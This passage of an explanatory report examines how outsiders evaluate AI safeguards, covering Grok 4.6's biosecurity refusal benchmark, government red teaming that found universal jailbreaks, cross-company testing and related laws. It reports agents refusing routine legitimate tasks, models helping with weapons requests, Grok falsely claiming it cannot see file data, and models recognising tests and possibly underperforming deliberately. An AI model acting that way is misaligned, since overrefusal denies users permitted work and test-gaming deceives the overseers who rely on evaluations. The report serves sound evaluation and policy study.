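The same records would have cleared up much of the July 2025 dispute, in which the anonymous Grok 4 tester couldn't tell whether a safeguard had failed or had never existed. The filter failed if the log shows that it read the request and passed it, and no filter ran if the log shows no verdict. An evaluator who can also switch the filters off learns whether the model refuses requests on its own, and one who gets a version without refusal training learns what the model could do if every safeguard failed.

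Some kinds of access also make rare failures easier to measure. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who can see the probability of each possible next piece of text get more accurate estimates than they would from sampling replies. Instead of sending a request hundreds of times, an evaluator with the probabilities can estimate how likely the model is to start complying. (This is only an approximation, because a reply can begin helpfully and then stop.)

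Evaluators with full access to the model can also use its internal numerical values to design attacks. Casper and colleagues consider this more efficient than guessing at wordings.

None of this shows whether the company ran its own tests. An evaluator needs records to establish that, and Charnock and colleagues describe how much a company might share. At a minimum, it gives yes-or-no statements, as when OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A fuller disclosure covers the methods, sample sizes and margins of error. The fullest includes complete reports and transcripts, which let an evaluator judge whether a low score reflected a real limit or a weak attempt. Dated transcripts would also have shown whether xAI ran its capability tests before it released Grok 4, which Hendrycks's statement and xAI's card both left unclear.

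Evaluators with more access still need ordinary testing. Google argued in 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It is too strong as a general rule, but source code alone doesn't show whether a chatbot refuses to explain a nerve agent. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that black-box tests don't depend on how a system works inside, so an evaluator can run the same test on every company's product.

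### LatchBio's test of Grok 4.6

On 1 September 2026, LatchBio, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems on biology, reported that of the models it had tested, Grok 4.6 was the best at refusing dangerous biological work while still doing legitimate work.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are models that can open files and run programs as well as write. The agents get 61 routine tasks adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that look like real research but conceal a hazard. A good agent does the first set and refuses the second. The July paper covers 16 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools. They refused between 1 and 62 per cent of the disguised tasks and between 7 and 74 per cent of the routine ones. Many refused legitimate work at least as often as hidden hazards, so their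 refusals did not indicate that a task was dangerous. Most refusals came from filters in the companies' APIs, which blocked the task before the agent had started to reason about it.

LatchBio's post about Grok 4.6 says it was the only model to score above 50 per cent on both halves of the test. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026), published the same day, gives the exact scores as 59.2 per cent of the disguised tasks refused and 64.8 per cent of the routine ones completed. LatchBio adds that nearly all the refusals came from the model rather than a filter, so here an outsider could say which layer of the safeguards was working.

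Forty-six tasks is a small sample. If they were drawn at random from all tasks of this kind, the 95 per cent interval for Grok's refusal rate would run from about 45 to 72 per cent, and repeating the same tasks would not narrow it much. Refusal rates also depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gave models three biology tasks, one of them worded to hide its malicious purpose. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused that one every time, but on one of the other two, only GPT-5.4 ever refused.

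xAI claims that Grok 4.6 refuses dangerous requests "more reliably than any other frontier system tested". On refusals alone this is doubtful, because one combination in the July paper had refused 62 per cent of the disguised tasks, slightly more than Grok's 59.2. The claim could still be right if LatchBio has since changed the tasks or the scoring. Grok's lead is clearer on the combined score, which xAI describes as a harmonic mean:

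score = 2 × (disguised tasks refused) × (routine tasks completed) / (disguised tasks refused + routine tasks completed)

An agent that refuses everything scores zero because it completes no routine work. LatchBio calls the score a "weighted sum", but a weighted sum would give such an agent credit for half the test. Grok 4.6 averaged 62.1 per cent across harnesses.

*RefusalBench* (2026), a separate test of 19 models, uses another measure, Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on hazardous requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones. If Grok 4.6 refused every routine task that it didn't complete, its J would be 59.2 − 35.2, or 24 percentage points. If it attempted some of those tasks and got them wrong, its J would be higher. Either measure is much more useful than the refusal rate alone, which a company can raise to 100 per cent by making its chatbot refuse every request.

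xAI calls LatchBio's analysis independent, and LatchBio's post mentions no payment. But LatchBio's *Latch Biosecurity*, a page advertising its services, offers audits, benchmarks and red teaming to leading AI developers, so xAI is at least a potential customer. The two companies also published on the same day, which suggests some coordination. A job advertisement, LatchBio's *Bioinformatics Engineer* (2026), says that AI labs use its benchmarks "to evaluate and train models". If xAI had trained Grok on similar tasks, the score might partly reflect practice. Neither company's post discusses this.

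There is also some evidence of LatchBio's independence. Its review, *Grok 4.6 is a Frontier Biology Model*, published the day after xAI released the model, praised Grok's accuracy and price but listed embarrassing faults. In more than 10 per cent of runs, for instance, Grok's reasoning included the false claim that it couldn't see data in its files. A company that only wanted to please xAI would probably have left that out.

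The result also applies to one version of one product. LatchBio says that the Grok 4.6 it tested for the September post did significantly better than earlier versions of Grok 4.6. xAI says the results in its August card are for the "final deployed checkpoint", but the model called Grok 4.6 seems to have changed within weeks. In August, xAI was selling Grok 4.6 through its API and its coding and office tools, with the consumer apps to follow later. LatchBio's figures therefore may not describe what someone using the Grok app would have seen.

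### Refusing 100 per cent and 59 per cent

xAI found that the same model refused 100 per cent of dangerous biology and chemistry queries in its own test. That doesn't contradict LatchBio's 59.2 per cent, because xAI tested whether Grok declines a dangerous question, while LatchBio tested whether it detects danger that someone has hidden in attached data or under a false label.

The tests also apply to different kinds of users. xAI's figure is the better guide to how a chatbot will respond to a beginner with bad intentions, who is likely to ask directly. LatchBio's figure is more relevant to someone who can disguise a weapon project as plausible research. Such a person probably has scientific training already, and is rarer than the beginner but could do more with the chatbot's help.

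The other 40.8 per cent is not an answer rate for ordinary harmful requests, because researchers built these tasks to be hard to recognise as harmful. An agent that fails to refuse a task may also fail to do it properly, and tests like this differ in how they count such cases. The test Reflection used for its Beam model counts any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even if it is wrong or incomplete.

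Reflection's test also avoids one weakness of xAI's test, in which xAI helped decide which prompts its own chatbot should refuse. Reflection used a set of 542 prompts written by SecureBio, 398 of which call for a refusal, and three models voted on whether each reply was a refusal. This arrangement is sensible and easy to copy. Reflection still ran the test itself, though, so readers depend on the company for everything except the choice of prompts.

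### Government institutes

Governments have set up their own teams of evaluators, who have no product to sell. The American team, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

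DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so CAISI could have run this test without the company's help. The result is unusually easy to check, because other researchers can download the same model and DeepSeek can't quietly change their copy. But it may not hold for a hosted chatbot, which may have filters that a downloaded model lacks, or for a modified copy, since anyone who has the weights can try to train the refusals away. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, so it isn't neutral, but a gap of 86 percentage points is too big to be explained by a slightly unfair choice of questions.

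For closed models, a government needs the developer's cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute has it from several companies. The institute often reports how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every harmful request in a subject. In a December 2025 report on trends, it said it had found one for every system it had tested, but the work was getting harder. For biological misuse, the time needed had risen from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

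The number of hours experts need to get past a safeguard is a better measure of its strength than the share of requests on a fixed list that the chatbot answers, because real attackers, like the experts, can change approach after a refusal. But another team might need less time because it is luckier or more skilled, and once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, everyone else can use it in minutes.

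The institute's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows that an evaluator can find a way past a model's safeguards and still be unable to say whether the product is safe. The model was very good at hacking, and OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep ordinary users from exploiting that. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks. The institute could not verify this itself.

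The independent finding therefore applied to a version that OpenAI later changed, and the public had only OpenAI's word about the version it released. Blocking the known jailbreaks is also an easier standard to meet, as it was when OpenAI replayed GAO's requests. The editor, Shakeel Hashim, acknowledged that the new safeguards might be sound and that OpenAI's monitoring of accounts would add some protection. He objected that outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards worked, and that a company has no obligation to listen to the evaluators it lets in.

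### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company used the other's API and relaxed some of its own outer safeguards for the other's tests.

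Anthropic set up simulated conversations in which a user tried to get help with serious crimes. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with requests about drugs, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, with little or no resistance. The reasoning model o3 did much better, and Anthropic judged it at least as well behaved as its own models on many of the tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but did somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks. The Claude models also declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions on a factual test.

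Competitors have the skill to run such tests and a motive to look hard for faults. They may also go easy on each other, since each knows the other will also publish, but Anthropic's findings about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 suggest that it did not go easy on OpenAI. The findings appeared about six weeks after employees of both companies had criticised xAI over Grok 4. Marks's complaint about xAI's missing documentation was fair, but xAI was clearly not the only company whose models were willing to answer harmful requests.

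Because each company had relaxed some safeguards, the results apply to the models rather than to ChatGPT or Claude as consumers use them. Each company had developed its tests around its own models, so a rival's model may have done badly just because the format was unfamiliar. Neither company audited the other's records, so Anthropic learned how GPT-4.1 behaved but not which tests OpenAI had run before releasing it.

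### Who controls the test

The developer usually chooses the evaluator. An evaluator that depends on repeat business has a reason to avoid upsetting its customers, even if nobody asks it to. Brundage and colleagues discuss the risks of having the audited company pay, and possible alternatives. For example, a regulator could assign auditors, or all developers could pay into a common fund that hires them. Without such changes, an evaluator can still state who paid, who chose the tests, and whether the company saw the report before publication, as LatchBio could have done in two sentences.

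Time is another constraint. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a specialist evaluator, and the British institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they can't design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. Under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. During a longer test, however, the company may keep changing the model until the version under test no longer resembles the one it releases.

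The British institute's trouble with GPT-5.5 and the early snapshot of Grok 4.20 given to outside evaluators both left doubt about how well the released version's safeguards worked. An evaluator could reduce that doubt by opening an ordinary account on release day and repeating the requests that had worked before. The account wouldn't show which layer blocked a request, but it would show whether those requests still worked.

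Companies also have legitimate reasons to restrict access. A version of the model without refusal training would be useful to criminals, and Charnock and colleagues concede that a malicious evaluator could misuse one. Evaluators who work for several developers might also carry secrets from one to another. Casper and colleagues propose a compromise in which the auditor can run any analysis on the company's own computers but can't copy the model. Other industries use temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and staff who escort visitors, and AI companies could probably do the same.

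A confidentiality agreement that protects a company's secrets can also keep a bad result from being published. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive details that aren't central to the findings. It would help if both sides agreed before the test on what the evaluator could publish, so that the company couldn't decide after seeing the results. If the evaluator also publishes its own report, readers can still consult it after a company edits its model card, as xAI did when it removed the British institute's name from Grok 4's.

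Casper and colleagues warn that a company could change how a model responds to an auditor's test cases without fixing the underlying fault. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping their questions private and replacing them regularly, though this secrecy has the same drawback as GAO's.

### Models that recognise a test

Even when the company is honest and the evaluator is independent, a test may give a misleading result if the model can recognise it as a test. xAI acknowledges in its December 2025 framework that a model may then change its behaviour, intentionally or not. In a safeguard evaluation, the model may refuse requests that it would answer for an ordinary user, making the product look safer than it is. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, it may deliberately underperform and seem less capable than it is.

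According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had low rates of deception in tests. The model might have been honest, or it might have behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by basing requests on real conversations, including their spelling mistakes and irrelevant details. Covert tests have an advantage because their requests come from an ordinary account, among millions of others. But a model that recognises typical red-teaming questions will still detect a covert test that uses them.

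Evaluators with deeper access can read the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested, although a model may recognise a test without writing that down. In a system card from February 2026, Anthropic describes a method that doesn't depend on what the model writes. The company suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test and reran several evaluations, including behavioural audits and a set of biology questions. If a model behaves worse with the patterns suppressed, its good behaviour probably depended in part on recognising the test. If nothing changes, the original result looks more reliable, though the researchers might have suppressed the wrong patterns. No one can do this through a consumer app, which is one of the strongest practical arguments for giving outside evaluators access to a model's internals.

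### What laws and pledges let the public check

In July 2025 nobody outside xAI could verify that it had run dangerous-capability evaluations. By December 2026 several laws and promises covered developers' claims about such evaluations, but under most of them the evidence goes to someone other than the public.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Had the law been in force when xAI released Grok 4, the company would have had to publish this summary on the day of release instead of 42 days later. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties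 of up to $1 million, and protects employees who report serious dangers.

The law makes it riskier to lie about testing, but it doesn't require an outside audit. It also lets companies redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which xAI quotes in its framework, covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that encourages suicide or explains how to make fentanyl could easily fall outside that definition.

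The European Union's AI Act gives officials much more power to check developers' claims. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and keep records, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine companies that don't comply. The Commission could therefore find out whether a company ran the tests it claims to have run. The public would learn this only if the Commission chose to publish its findings, and much of what companies hand over is confidential.

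Illinois is due to introduce audits from 2028. In April 2026 Transformer described a bill there that would build on California's law by verifying whether companies follow their own safety policies. To do that properly, an auditor has to check for the tests that a policy promises. But a company with a vague policy would pass more easily than one with a strict policy. The weapons section of xAI's June 2026 framework no longer has the old 1-in-20 limit, so the framework would leave an auditor little to measure against.

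*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to allowing this. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, but his post did not commit xAI. Evaluators inside a company could see tests as they happen instead of relying on the company's later account. They could also check the final version of a model, which the British institute was unable to do with GPT-5.5. However, companies can withdraw these promises.

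| Measure | Who gets the evidence | Could the public verify that tests took place? |
|---|---|---|
| California's law, since January 2026 | The public gets the company's own summary | Only in part. A false claim is illegal, but nobody outside has to check it. |
| EU enforcement powers, since August 2026 | The European Commission | Not directly. The Commission can check and may publish what it finds. |
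| Illinois's audits, from 2028 | An outside auditor | Possibly, if the auditor's findings are public and the company's policy names specific tests. |
| Embedded evaluators, pledged in September 2026 | Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Only if the evaluators can publish without the company's approval. |
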